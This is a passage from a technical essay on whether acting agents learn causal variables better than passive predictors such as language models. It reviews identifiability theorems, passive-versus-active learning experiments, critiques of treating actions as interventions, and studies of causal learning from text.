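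With one viewer, the problem has no solution in general. Suppose the television has two channels, and each is equally likely to come next. Perhaps the remote has two buttons that always work, and the viewer presses each of them half the time. Or perhaps each button brings up its own channel only three times in four, and the other channel otherwise. Pressing each button half the time still makes both channels equally likely, so no amount of video of this viewer can settle how reliable the buttons are. (The numbers come from Schur's proof.)

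Schur's solution is to compare several demonstrators, who in this example are viewers. The learner sees an observation o, the next observation o′ and the identity e of the demonstrator, but never the action a. The probabilities then satisfy

p(o′ | o, e) = Σₐ π_e(a | o) · p(o′ | o, a)

where π_e(a | o) is the probability that demonstrator e chooses action a on observing o. The learner can estimate the left side and wants to know both factors on the right. Only the first factor depends on the demonstrator. This is the exclusion restriction: the viewer's identity affects the next channel only through the viewer's actions. It fails if the viewers own different televisions. The learner must also know how many actions there are, and the next observation must not depend on anything earlier than the current observation and action.

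Many pairs of factors still satisfy the equation. Schur selects the pair in which the probability distributions of the actions' effects span the smallest volume. This pair provably matches the true factors, up to the names of the actions, under two main conditions. No action's effect may be a weighted combination of the others', and the demonstrators' policies must be "sufficiently scattered".

With two actions, the second condition is strict. In every situation, some demonstrator must always choose the first action and another must always choose the second. Suppose that pressing a button always changes the channel, and that the channel also changes 10% of the time when nobody presses. If one viewer never presses and another always does, the learner sees the channel change in 10% of the first viewer's cases and 100% of the second's, and correctly takes these to be the effects of not pressing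 and pressing. But if the second viewer presses only half the time, the learner sees the channel change in 55% of her cases and concludes that pressing changes it 55% of the time. The second viewer wouldn't make this mistake, because she knows when she pressed.

The condition is easier to meet with three actions. Each policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are the policies that always choose the same action. The demonstrators' points must surround the largest circle that fits inside the triangle. No demonstrator has to always choose the same action, but for each action, some demonstrators must never choose it.

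The learner still doesn't know which action is which, and could in principle use different names for the same action in different situations. Schur proves that each action keeps the same name in every situation if the effects vary continuously, the space of observations is connected, and no two actions ever have the same effect. A few labelled actions are then enough to show which name belongs to which action. Labels can also help without such a theorem. Schur mentions that Baker and colleagues used a small amount of labelled gameplay in 2022 to train a model that infers the actions in internet videos.

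Demonstrator identity thus substitutes for the regime label. It can give a spectator the agent's knowledge of its own actions, but only under assumptions that the agent doesn't need and the spectator usually can't check. In the 55% example, nothing in the video would show that the second viewer pressed only half the time.

Even a complete record of actions may not reveal the latent variables. In *CausalWAM*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that learns to stack blocks from demonstrations. The positions of the blocks influence the demonstrator's movements, but the tablecloth does not. Even so, a model whose latents mix the blocks with the tablecloth can fit the images and actions as well as one that keeps them separate. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a sparsity constraint, which lets the actions depend on no more latents than they truly do. They prove that this separates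 the latents that influence the actions from the rest without interventions, under further conditions on how the actions vary with the latents. The relevant latents may still be mixed with one another. The demonstrator's actions are effects of the latents in this setting, so recording them is more like adding a sensor than performing an experiment.

### Choosing the experiments

A learner that acts can also choose what to try next. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012, first published 2005) calculate how many experiments it takes to find all the arrows among N observed variables. If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are always enough and, in the worst case, necessary. If an experiment may randomise any number of variables independently of one another, the worst case falls to log₂(N) + 1,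 rounded down. For 16 variables, the worst case is 15 experiments with one variable at a time and 5 with no limit. Their formula gives 11 experiments if the limit is two variables per experiment, and 7 if it is four.

The learner needs fewer experiments because each one tests many pairs of variables at once. An experiment that randomises X but not Y shows whether X directly affects Y. One that randomises neither shows whether there is an arrow between them, though not always its direction, and one that randomises both shows nothing about the pair. Suppose there are eight variables, numbered in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the other two digits. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so for every pair some experiment randomises exactly one of them. Only variable 111 causes difficulty.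 All three experiments randomise it, which cuts it off from its causes, so the learner cannot tell whether it has any. A fourth run without intervention solves this. With seven variables, the learner can leave the label 111 unused and needs only three experiments.

Anyone could write down this list before the first experiment and hand it to somebody else. Eberhardt and colleagues report from their earlier work that choosing each experiment based on earlier results doesn't improve the worst case of N − 1. In that case there is an arrow between every two variables, and the experimenter happens to randomise the last effect first, then the second-to-last, and so on. Each experiment shows only that the randomised variable has no effect on those not yet tested.

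However, the worst case is not typical. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) reports simulations on random graphs that can contain feedback loops. Adaptive choice needed fewer interventions than picking variables at random or picking the most connected one, and it came close to a theoretical minimum. The simulations used an idealised procedure for analysing the observational data. According to *FOCUS* (2026), most adaptive methods based on graph theory make a similar idealisation, assuming that the learner already knows the observational equivalence class accurately.

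Eberhardt and colleagues also assume no hidden variables and no feedback when deriving their bounds. For N observed variables with hidden common causes, they conjecture that N experiments are enough if each intervenes on one variable, or 2log₂(N) if each can intervene on several. Neither figure covers the harder task of finding the variables.

Being able to choose experiments therefore reduces the number a learner needs, sometimes greatly, but it doesn't change what a completed set of experiments can establish. A spectator with the full records can infer as much as the experimenter. However, the records may not include the experiment the spectator needs, because which experiments are useful depends on the models a learner is still considering, and the experimenter may have been considering different ones.

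### Two learners and one stream of data

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein compared active and passive learners by raising kittens in the dark and putting them in pairs into a lit carousel. One kitten walked freely, and its movements carried the other around, so both received equivalent visual stimulation. Only the active kitten in each pair learned to guide its behaviour properly by sight.

The kitten experiment is weaker evidence for the value of acting than it may seem, because the two kittens received different data. The active kitten could relate what it saw to its own steps, while the passive kitten's view changed for reasons unrelated to its own leg movements. The experiment can't show how the passive kitten would have done if it had also received data on the actions that changed its view.

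Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a version of the experiment in which both learners' data include the actions taken. They trained pairs of neural networks on Atari games. Each network estimates how much reward will follow each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Only one network in each pair played to generate the training data, and both trained on the same batches of observations, actions and rewards, in the same order. The networks had the same architecture and differed only in their random initial weights.

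The passive networks generally played much worse. After 100 million steps, the two networks in a pair ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of situations, averaged over 57 games.

Both networks had the same data and the same architecture, so a difference in equivalence class can't explain this. The data also included some alternative actions, because the active network occasionally moved at random. Ostrovski and colleagues point out that a learner with a separate table entry for every situation and action can avoid extrapolation errors if it has enough data. A neural network, however, extrapolates from common cases to rare ones, and may overrate an action that hardly ever occurs in the data. The active network corrects this error when it tries the action and gets a poor result, but the passive network gets no new data that would correct it.

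Several further experiments fit this explanation. The gap shrank when the active network made more random moves. It shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive network's data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50%. Extra training on the same data made the passive network worse. In another test, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained network, let the original keep playing without further training, and trained the copy on the original's games. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games, even though it started out playing well and the data came from the same policy it started with.

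One result from Ostrovski and colleagues suggests that acting affects what a network represents. When the passive network shared all but the last layer with the active network, and trained only that last layer on the data, it played as well as the active network. The data were therefore good enough for competent play using the active network's features, but had not led the passive network to learn equally useful features itself. Ostrovski and colleagues offer a less interesting explanation, that the passive network may have done better because a network with fewer trainable layers has less room to extrapolate badly. Game scores alone can't show whether the two networks represented different variables.

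Later experiments help separate gaps in the data from failures of training. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison on 55 Atari games, with a mostly passive agent that produced 10% of the data. Both agents again trained on the same batches, but the mostly passive agent still did much worse. Coverage alone can't explain the gap, since the data covered the same situations and actions for both agents. The data did differ in how closely they matched each agent's own policy. Lin and colleagues found a similar drop in performance in groups of agents that pool their data, and reduced it by having each agent also learn to predict the others' estimates of reward. The agents still got most of their data from one another, so at least part of the problem lay in the training method.

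The networks in these experiments learn the value of actions, whereas the argument is about models of the world. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant because its agents learn to predict the next observation and reward from the current state and action, and then train their policies inside this learned model. Across 31 tasks, mostly in simulated robotics, passive agents again tended to do worse. In a maze, the places on the active agent's final route had a median of 650 visits in the training data, compared with 54.5 for a passive agent that had all the data from the start and 37 for one that received them in the original order. The passive agents had wandered into parts of the maze that the data hardly covered, where their predictions were poor.

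Chen and colleagues also gave passive agents a world model equivalent to the active agent's throughout training. They still fell behind, to varying degrees, so differences in how the agents model the world don't explain the whole gap. Adding data from exploration, which a passive learner can receive from someone else, remedied the shortfall, and so did letting the agent act a little. With an adaptive schedule, new interaction equal to about 6% of the existing dataset was enough to match the active agent.

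The tandem experiments therefore support a different claim from the identifiability theorems. When the data fit several models, or the learner uses the data imperfectly, a learner's own actions keep testing the model it has settled on, while records of another learner's actions mostly test that other learner's model. Two learners may then reach different models from the same data, even when an ideal learner could have found the right one without acting.

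## Whether an agent's actions are the interventions the theorems assume

The third premise, that agents obtain interventional data, equates an action in the world, such as a robot arm pushing a ball, with an intervention, which is an operation in a mathematical model. The theorems apply to a robot only if some rule determines which variable or variables its push intervenes on. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that researchers usually leave this rule unstated, and that the obvious way of stating it makes causal models impossible to test.

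### Sofia and Omar

Their argument begins with the dialogue that supplied the quantities A and B. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and tells Omar, who has the data, to check by setting B to 5. If she is right, A will keep its usual distribution. After Omar's first attempt, B still varies, with a variance of 7, and Sofia points out that B has to be exactly 5. He tries something else, and this time B is always 5 but A is always 1. Sofia tells him that he has intervened on A as well. On the third attempt, B is 5 and A has its usual distribution, and Sofia announces that she was right.

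Sofia's experiment could not have contradicted her prediction, because she accepted an attempt only when it gave the predicted result. The statement "If you make B equal 5 without changing the distribution of A, then A will have its usual distribution" is true whichever variable is the cause. If B had caused A, setting B to 5 would have given A a mean of 2.5, and she could have dismissed that attempt too by claiming Omar had disturbed A.

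Jørgensen and colleagues use the word "interpretation" for a rule that takes an action and returns the interventions it counts as, if any. Sofia's interpretation applies the mathematical definition of an intervention directly to actions. The action must give the target variable the intended distribution, every other variable must depend on its causes as before, and no dependence may appear that the causal graph rules out. These three conditions all hold exactly when the action has the result that the model predicts. An action with any other result does not count as the intervention, so it cannot refute the model. Under this interpretation, every causal model that fits the observational data passes every possible experiment, whether its arrow runs from A to B or from B to A. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call the interpretation circular.

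### Four reasonable demands that conflict

To see whether a better interpretation exists, Jørgensen and colleagues list what one might want from it. They take for granted that an action counts as an intervention only if it gives the target variables the intended distribution. They then add four demands:

- D1: An action whose result matches the model's prediction for an intervention counts as that intervention.
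- D2: An action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- D3: Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller has listed.
- D4: An action that creates a dependence the graph rules out does not count as an intervention at all.

Any interpretation that meets all four is the circular one, at least for actions that change something. Suppose an action counts as setting B to 5. By D4, its result is consistent with the graph, so some intervention in the model reproduces that result, if necessary by replacing every mechanism at once. If this intervention is added to the list, the action counts as the added intervention by D1 and still counts as setting B to 5 by D3. By D2, the model must then predict the same result for both. The action therefore had the result that the model predicts for setting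 B to 5, so no action that counts as setting B to 5 can contradict the model.

Anyone who wants a testable causal model therefore has to drop at least one of the four. One way to drop D2 is to say that an action intervenes on a variable if it sets that variable as intended, even if it also changes others. Omar's second attempt then counts as setting B to 5, and it refutes Sofia's model because A was always 1. Jørgensen and colleagues call this the single-node interpretation, since a model is safe from refutation under it if every action changes only one variable. Another option is to drop D1 and count only perfect interventions. If an action cuts one variable off from its causes and also alters how another depends on its own causes, it then counts as a perfect intervention on the first, and the prediction fails because of the side effect on the second. If only D4 is dropped, a model whose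 graph has an arrow between every two variables still can't be refuted. Jørgensen and colleagues also give an interpretation that drops only D3, but they don't expect it to be useful.

Their last proposal drops D1 and D2 and counts only the simplest action that sets the variable as intended. Suppose researchers pay inactive volunteers to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, and the volunteers start exercising to make up for it. Smoking plus exercise is not the simplest way to take up smoking, so the study does not show what smoking does to the heart. This agrees with common sense, but it requires a definition of "simplest". In one of their examples, an agent can stand in any of three positions on the left or three on the right, and two of the left-hand positions give a reward. A model that says going left is rewarded two times in three is correct if the simplest way of going left is to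 pick a left-hand position at random. If the simplest way is the one with the fewest steps, the agent always goes to the nearest left-hand position, which gives no reward.

How much this matters depends on the system. A researcher who sets the activation of one artificial neuron knows what the intervention is, because the network's wiring is the causal graph. Jørgensen and colleagues regard this case as an exception. A robot's push is a less clearly defined intervention, but clearer than an attempt to make a language model more honest. Developers might try any of several training methods to do that, and nobody has established whether these count as the same intervention on honesty.

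### A model that is identified and still wrong

A learner whose data satisfy all of a theorem's assumptions can still learn a causal model that makes false predictions. In an example by Jørgensen and colleagues, latent A causes latent B, and the learner observes a linear mixture of the two. All variances are 1 throughout.

| Regime | Mean of A | Mean of B | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 0 | ½ |
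| Action 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

The learner has data from the first three rows. Action 1 shifts A, and B responds through its usual mechanism. Action 2 gives B a new distribution that no longer depends on A. These are perfect single-node interventions, one on each latent, so by the theorem of Squires and colleagues the learner can recover both latents and the arrow between them, up to order and scale.

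Then somebody performs action 3. It gives A the same distribution as action 1 did, so it counts as the same intervention under both the single-node interpretation and the one that counts only perfect interventions. The model predicts a mean of ½ for B, but the actual mean is 1, because action 3 also raised B directly. The theorem is still true, since it concerns only the regimes in the data. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing correct predictions requires assumptions about every action anybody might take, including those the learner has never seen.

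This is a difficulty for agents because they act in new ways after they have learned. A robot that learned by pushing balls with a fingertip may later use a broom. But the difficulty doesn't directly affect convergence. Two robots with the same fingertip data would recover the same latents and arrow, and both would be wrong about the broom. Their shared model would not be a causal abstraction for the larger set of actions, because it would not predict the effects of using the broom.

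### A robot at a table

Suppose a robot moves balls around on a table and watches them through a camera. The latents are the balls' positions, and the mixing function turns them into pixels.

Most of the theorems require interventions that change one latent at a time. That requirement ruled out the latents rotated by 45 degrees. If the robot may have moved both balls, the rotated model fits again. It needs an arrow from W1 to W2, and in it, the rise in the variance of Z1 comes from a change to the mechanisms of both W1 and W2, which raises the variance of W1 to 2.5 and makes W2 depend on W1. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a general version. If interventions may change any number of mechanisms, any set of variables whose distribution changes under every action fits some causal model, and a set of two or more fits several.

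If the robot knows that its actions sometimes move several balls together, it is in the situation that Li and colleagues describe, and under their other assumptions it can still learn a coarser but correct model. If it wrongly assumes that each action moves one ball, it may learn something false. Jørgensen and colleagues construct a case with two binary variables, in which the first causes the second. The first is a fair coin, and the second matches it 60% of the time. Setting the second variable also disturbs the first, which then matches the second 60% of the time. Setting the first variable makes the second a fair coin. Interventions without side effects would give exactly the same data if the second variable caused the first, so a learner that assumes there are no side effects infers the wrong causal direction. The side effects have to be exactly the right size for this to happen, and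 Jørgensen and colleagues mention earlier proposals to rule out such fine-tuning. More typical side effects might produce data that fit neither model, and the learner could then at least tell that something was wrong.

Coarser variables can help when an agent's actions may change several variables at once. Suppose two weights lie on a scale, and the robot sometimes replaces one of them and sometimes both. Under the single-node interpretation, a model with a variable for each weight fails, because an action that sets the first may also change the second. A model in which the total weight causes the reading correctly predicts the results of all the same actions. Jørgensen and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, in which a high-level model is valid and the detailed one is not.

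It works because the reading depends only on the total. Their cholesterol example shows what happens when the outcome also depends on which part of the total changes. In its invented numbers, a unit of "bad" LDL cholesterol raises a heart disease score by 2 and a unit of "good" HDL lowers it by 1. Observational data on total cholesterol suggest that each unit raises the score by ½. Adding a unit of either kind raises the total by 1, but the score rises by 2 if the unit is LDL and falls by 1 if it is HDL. Jørgensen and colleagues show that no causal model of total cholesterol and heart disease is valid here under the single-node interpretation, whichever way the arrow points. A learner can therefore merge variables safely only if they affect everything else through the quantity that replaces them.

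The theorems that guarantee recovery of every latent also assume that the robot can change every latent. But the robot may be unable to reach a ball on a high shelf or change the slope of the table. The model it learns is then again less detailed, since its actions may not be enough to determine how the unreachable latents divide up or which way some of the arrows point. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that a causal model can be useful even if nobody can change some of its variables. Doctors can change which patients get a treatment but not the patients' backgrounds or how their bodies respond. If those mechanisms stay the same whatever the doctors do, the model correctly predicts the effects of different treatment policies.

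The mixing function also has to stay the same across regimes, but turning the camera changes it. If the robot turns the camera slightly right, both balls move left in the image by about the same amount, so their midpoint shifts while the distance between them stays the same. A learner that mistakes this for a single-node intervention on the scene has to reject the two positions as latents, because both seem to have changed, but it can accept the midpoint and the distance. Turning the camera has then led the robot away from the positions, which it would have discovered by pushing the balls.

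The natural fix is to treat the camera's angle as another latent. The mixing function is then fixed, and turning the camera is a single-node intervention on the angle. But the theorems also require that the image determine all the latents. Against a blank background, turning the camera right looks the same as sliding both balls left, so the image cannot determine both the angle and the positions. A visible table edge would solve this problem, but when the robot's own arm hides a ball, the image cannot determine that ball's position, whatever else is in view. The robot has information about when it turned the camera or moved its arm, but this helps only if the learning method uses it.

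The theorems also assume that the robot chooses its actions independently of the other latents, but a useful policy responds to what the robot sees. Suppose the robot pushes ball 1 only when ball 2 is to the right of centre, and that the position of ball 2 is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. In the data from these pushes, the average position of ball 2 is about 0.8, although nobody touched it. A learner that compares these data with data collected without pushes would conclude that the push affects both balls.

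*Decision making, symmetry and structure* (Johnston, Ong and Williamson, 2025) gives an example of the same problem. A machine has two arms, one of which always pays $100 while the other pays nothing. The first player knows which arm pays. An onlooker who doesn't know that the player has this knowledge sees that the arm the player picks always pays, which is also what the onlooker would see if the player's choice made the arm pay.

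A responsive policy can also add an arrow. If the robot always puts ball 1 next to ball 2, ball 1's position comes to depend on ball 2's, even if it didn't before. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with three variables where X affects Y and Z is unconnected to either. After the action, Y depends half as strongly on X as before and also depends on Z. Someone who checks only how Y depends on X would see an ordinary soft intervention. A robot can avoid both problems by choosing at random when and where to push, as in a randomised trial, but a robot carrying out a task mostly doesn't act at random.

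Finally, the theorems assume that the variables and arrows are the same before and after an action. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, describes a robot that sets up rows of dominoes and then pushes one over. If it pushes the leftmost domino to the right, each domino's fall causes its right-hand neighbour to fall, but if it pushes the rightmost one to the left, every arrow reverses. A single graph covering both cases would need arrows in both directions between neighbours, and the theorems exclude such loops. The assumption also fails when a robot breaks an object in two or glues two together, because the set of latent variables changes.

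A robot that cannot move balls separately, or cannot reach some of them, learns less, but what it learns can still be correct. A moving camera, a responsive policy or a reversed row of dominoes is a worse problem, because each changes something that the proofs hold constant across datasets. The theorems then guarantee nothing, and more data of the same kind may only make the robot more confident in the wrong latents. If the robot notices the problem, it can often fix it by adding a variable or by acting at random.

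### Actions with precedent

People often predict the effects of their actions successfully without checking whether those actions meet the theorems' assumptions, so there should be some general reason why treating an action as an intervention often works. To find one, Johnston and colleagues ask what would justify treating a decision maker's options as interventions. They start from decision models, which assign each option a probability distribution over outcomes and make no further causal assumptions.

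In their main example, a novelist wonders whether to write a romance or a science fiction novel. She has data on other books' genres and sales and on their authors' average past sales, and a causal discovery method has produced a graph in which genre affects sales. Suppose that romance novels sell better, even among authors with the same past sales. The genre variable in the graph is the bookseller's classification, but her option is to try to write a romance, and she may be bad at it. She could also write pure science fiction designed to make the bookseller's software classify it as romance, and it would be unreasonable to expect the graph to predict how that book would sell.

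She could treat her decision as an intervention if the books had "conditionally independent and identical responses". This means that a single unknown rule gives the probabilities of a book's sales from its genre and its author's past sales. The same rule must hold for every book in the data and for her next book, whatever she decides. Given that rule, one book's sales must also not depend on the other books. The assumption is reasonable for a light switch or a function in a computer program. It fails if cases interact. For example, giving one person $100 makes that person richer, but giving everybody $100 also raises prices.

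Johnston and colleagues find the assumption implausible for most decisions, and they prove a theorem that explains why. If the assumption held, the author should learn nothing more from her own books once she had unlimited data about other people's. Even knowing how 999 of her own novels had sold would not change her prediction for the next one. Hardly anyone would accept this, since her own books are probably a better guide to her future sales than books by strangers.

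Their weaker assumption, precedent, is roughly that people have already done everything the decision maker might do, in all the circumstances in which she might do it, and that the results are in the data. She doesn't need to know which records match her own case. More exactly, let X be the recorded input, Y the outcome and E the unrecorded circumstances that also affect Y. The same rule must determine Y from X and E in the old data and in her case, and every combination of X and E that her action could produce must have positive probability in the old data.

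Precedent alone is not enough, because her action might make some circumstances much more common than they were. Johnston and colleagues add an observation that can rule out this worry. Suppose X is body mass index, Y is mortality and E is the method of losing weight, and a further variable Z records whether each person went to a dietician or a surgeon. Suppose also that, among people with the same body mass index, 80% of the dieticians' clients dieted and the rest had surgery, while only 10% of the surgeons' patients dieted. If 5% of dieters and 10% of surgical patients died, mortality would be 6% among the dieticians' clients and 9.5% among the surgeons' patients. If the data instead show the same mortality in both groups, the method apparently makes no difference once body mass index is known. (The percentages are only for illustration.)

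The two groups could also have the same mortality by coincidence, for example if the surgeons' patients were healthier to begin with by exactly the right amount. A technical condition excludes such coincidences, and Johnston and colleagues defend it with the common idea that separate causal mechanisms are not precisely tuned to one another. From precedent, this condition and the observed independence, they prove that Y responds to X in the decision maker's case as it does in the data. She may then treat her attempt to lose weight as an intervention on body mass index.

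They acknowledge that finite data can show only approximate independence, and that it isn't clear when the unrecorded circumstances have the causal structure the proof needs. They also acknowledge that an action may have side effects that change Y without changing X. They suggest testing the principle on cases with both observational and experimental data.

Their result somewhat reassures users of the theorems, but it doesn't support the argument that agents have an advantage. It concerns variables that have already been chosen and recorded, so it doesn't show how a robot could find latents in pixels. The data are also passive. A learner that has only watched people can predict the effects of its own future actions if they resemble what those people did. The theorem doesn't cover actions without precedent, where an agent's own experiments would add most.

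### Learning to intervene

Cohen starts with the agent's actions and asks which variables would make them interventions. In his framework, an action is a policy that runs until it stops, such as "place this domino there", and transforms one state of the world into another. A process then runs (the dominoes fall) and the agent records the outcome. The agent also has a simplified model with its own states, actions and process. The model is accurate if acting in the world and then describing the new state always gives the same result as describing the old state and then applying the model's version of the action. The same must hold for the process. This condition defines precisely what it means for a model's action to stand for a real one, and it's one way to supply the connection that Jørgensen and colleagues find missing.

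Cohen calls an action effective if it gives a variable a particular value whatever the state was before. Placing a ball on a mark is effective, but nudging it isn't, because where it ends up depends on where it started. He argues that one variable can determine another after an action without causing it. If a robot sets up a whole row of dominoes in exactly one way, the outcome is always the same, so every variable trivially determines every other. He defines a mechanism as a predictor that stays correct when the agent also takes other actions. The predictor "if the first domino falls, the fifth falls" stops being correct when the robot removes the third.

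He also points out that clean interventions on independent mechanisms give the same result in either order, while a later intervention on the same variable overwrites an earlier one. A robot could check whether its own skills behave this way. Placing ball 1 and then ball 2 gives the same arrangement as placing them in the other order. Placing ball 1 twice leaves only the second placement, whereas the effects of two nudges add up.

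In Cohen's view, an agent must learn to intervene, just as it must learn its variables. He notes that treating each motor command as an intervention doesn't produce very interesting interventions, so the third premise is more plausible for agents that have practised intervening than for agents in general.

But what the variables are also depends partly on the skills. Suppose a second robot has two arms linked by gears, with one control that can put the midpoint between the balls anywhere and another that sets the distance between them. These two skills pass the same checks, since they give the same result in either order and each overwrites its own earlier effect. For this robot, the midpoint and the distance are the variables it can change one at a time. Jørgensen and colleagues likewise conclude that there is no unique causal representation, because whether a representation is causal depends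 on the interpretation and the interventions in question.

This qualifies the earlier conclusion that learners with different interventions reach compatible results. That conclusion assumed a single true set of latents behind both learners' data. The two robots can predict the same things, since each robot's pair of variables determines the other's, but neither pair is a coarser version of the other. So even agents that satisfy every assumption of the theorems may converge on the same variables only if they can take roughly the same actions.

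## Whether pretraining data are observational

The other half of the third premise is that predictors do not obtain interventional data. In pretraining, a language model only predicts text that already exists, but people wrote much of that text after changing something and seeing what happened. Reports of drug trials, complaints about failed recipes and programmers' accounts of how they found a bug all describe interventions and their results.

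A predictor trained on such text might learn causal facts, for example that aspirin relieves headaches, or a strategy for discovering new ones, such as changing one ingredient at a time. It might also learn causal latent variables, which it would have to infer from observations that don't name them. The argument about convergence depends mainly on these variables, but most of the evidence concerns facts and strategies.

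### Pearl's claim and his concession

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl argued that any system that only optimises a property of the observed data cannot get beyond association. In one of his examples, old sales records cannot show what would happen if a shop doubled a price, even if they cover a time when the price was that high, because the market may have been different then. A child, by contrast, learns the effects of interventions by playing with things.

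The claim follows from the causal hierarchy theorem if the data are observational. But Pearl wrote more broadly that "passive observations" cannot reveal the effects of interventions, and the theorem doesn't cover everything a learner receives passively. He later accepted much of this point. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked him whether AI programs were still at the lowest level of the causal hierarchy, as the two had written in a book five years earlier. Pearl replied that the restrictions no longer hold when the data are text, because text may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals.

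Pearl tried ChatGPT on a story from a book he co-wrote, in which a captain signals two soldiers to shoot a prisoner. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if one soldier had not fired. After some prompting, ChatGPT answered correctly that the other soldier's shot would still have killed him. Pearl thought a system trained on data from actual firing squads, rather than on text about causes, could not even have understood the question.

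He kept the rest of his criticism, telling Mackenzie that ChatGPT has no causal model into which it could fit new knowledge, so its success would not carry over to a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure. He rated reinforcement learning, in which the learner acts, only slightly higher, at "level one and three-fourths", because a program that has tried many chess moves cannot infer the effect of a move it hasn't tried, or of two interventions together. In his view, both kinds of learner need a causal model, and humans are born with a template for one. He seems to still hold this view. A summary of his January 2026 interview, published with Making Sense's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), again cites the ladder of causation (another name for the three levels) as a mathematical limit on language models.

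*Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test* (Tiehen) explains why the theorem does not settle what a language model can learn. Even if causal relations are unobservable, the words "cause" and "would have" are as visible in text as the word "red", so a system that learns only associations between words can still learn to answer causal questions. The report of a randomised drug trial is observational data about how people write, since nobody altered the writing, but it is interventional data about the drug.

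Tiehen adds that such a system would depend entirely on human minds that act and imagine, and he concludes that Pearl's test is a poor measure of causal understanding. This matters less for convergence, which concerns the abstractions a learner ends up with rather than whether it deserves credit for them.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed reply to Pearl's original claim in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They distinguish passive data from observational data and also argue, more surprisingly, that a passive learner can learn how to discover causal relations absent from its training data.

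Lampinen and colleagues consider a learner trained on records of an expert who deals with many systems, each with its own causal graph. The expert first sets every variable in turn and watches how the others respond, then uses the results to reach a goal, such as making one of the variables as large as possible. The experiments follow the same sequence for every system, so the learner can imitate them without knowing anything about the graph. By carrying out the sequence on a new system, it gets the information it needs about the new graph. It then only has to turn those results into the right action, which it can learn to do from passive examples. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that nothing in principle prevents a passive learner from doing this, provided that it can intervene at test time. Whether a real neural network generalizes in this way is an empirical question.

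They tested this on systems of five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph in every episode. The network had five steps to set variables, and then had to maximise a variable that the environment specified. It learned only by predicting the expert's actions. In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the test episodes, D lay on the strongest path to E, and in the hardest condition setting D was the best way to raise E. The network had separate inputs and actions for each variable, so nothing in its architecture made it treat D like the others. It still obtained close to the maximum reward.

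Simple rules, such as repeating whichever action led to the highest value of E during the experiments, also do fairly well in this task. Lampinen and colleagues compared the network's choices with those of this rule, a rule that picks the action with the largest effect, and two rules based on correlations. The network's choices matched the optimal choices more often than they matched those of any of the rules.

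The ability to intervene was essential. A version of the network that could only observe samples from each new system, both in training and at test time, did much worse, even on graphs of the kind it had trained on. The original network had passively learned how to obtain and use interventional data, but it still needed such data about each new system. Variety in the training data also mattered. The original data covered 1,277 graph structures. With 428, the network generalized less well, and with 195 it generalized poorly and began to overfit.

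A further experiment used ten variables, but only five mattered in each episode. A cue marked the relevant ones, and the expert experimented only on those. Lampinen and colleagues kept some sets of variables out of the training data. When the cue marked one of these sets at test time, the network set each relevant variable once and left the others alone, so it had learned more than a fixed list of actions.

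### Explanations that choose between hypotheses

In these tasks the network receives each variable as a separate number. Another set of tasks by Lampinen and colleagues uses pixels instead. The objects on the screen differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode only one of these features matters, and the network isn't told which. It gets a reward for picking up the object that is unique in that feature. It first has three trials with a magic wand that can change an object's features. It might make one object a unique shape, pick it up and see whether a reward follows. On a final trial without the wand, each object is unique in a different feature, and the network has to use what it has learned to choose among them.

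A network trained on an expert's records learned these tasks and generalized to new combinations of features and harder starting arrangements. During training, it also had to predict short explanations, for example that the important feature was shape and the chosen object was the only square. Networks trained without the explanations learned and generalized less readily.

Explanations had an even larger effect in a version without the wand. The rewarded object in the training data was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards could not show which of the three mattered. When these unique features later belonged to different objects, networks trained to predict explanations about shape chose by shape, and those trained to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

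Three hypotheses fit the rewards equally well, so they form a small equivalence class. The explanation lets the learner choose one of them without intervening. But the learner adopts whichever concept the explainer mentions, even if it is wrong, whereas an experiment would have tested whether it was right.

Lampinen and colleagues also converted the game with the wand into text and tried it on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. The prompt contained four example games, in which the important feature was always one of the same two out of three. In the test game, it was the third. Chinchilla could solve the test game only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. With both in the prompt, it still did far better than chance when the final trial had an unexpected fourth object.

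The result depended heavily on the prompt, however. Lampinen and colleagues chose the best of ten candidate prompts for each condition, judging them on games with the two familiar features. The expert in the examples always tested colour, shape and texture in that order, so Chinchilla saw the remaining feature tested, though never successfully. When the expert instead stopped testing after finding the answer, and texture was the remaining feature, the examples never showed a test of texture, and performance in the test game fell drastically. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a text predictor can extend a strategy from a few examples than that it had already learned one in pretraining. Chinchilla also dates from 2022, so its failures when given no explanations are weak evidence about current models.

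Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are small and without loops, that the space of possible experiments is narrow, and that their agents have exactly the right number of inputs and actions. They also expect learners with some active training to generally develop more robust causal strategies.

### Experts who know more than they record

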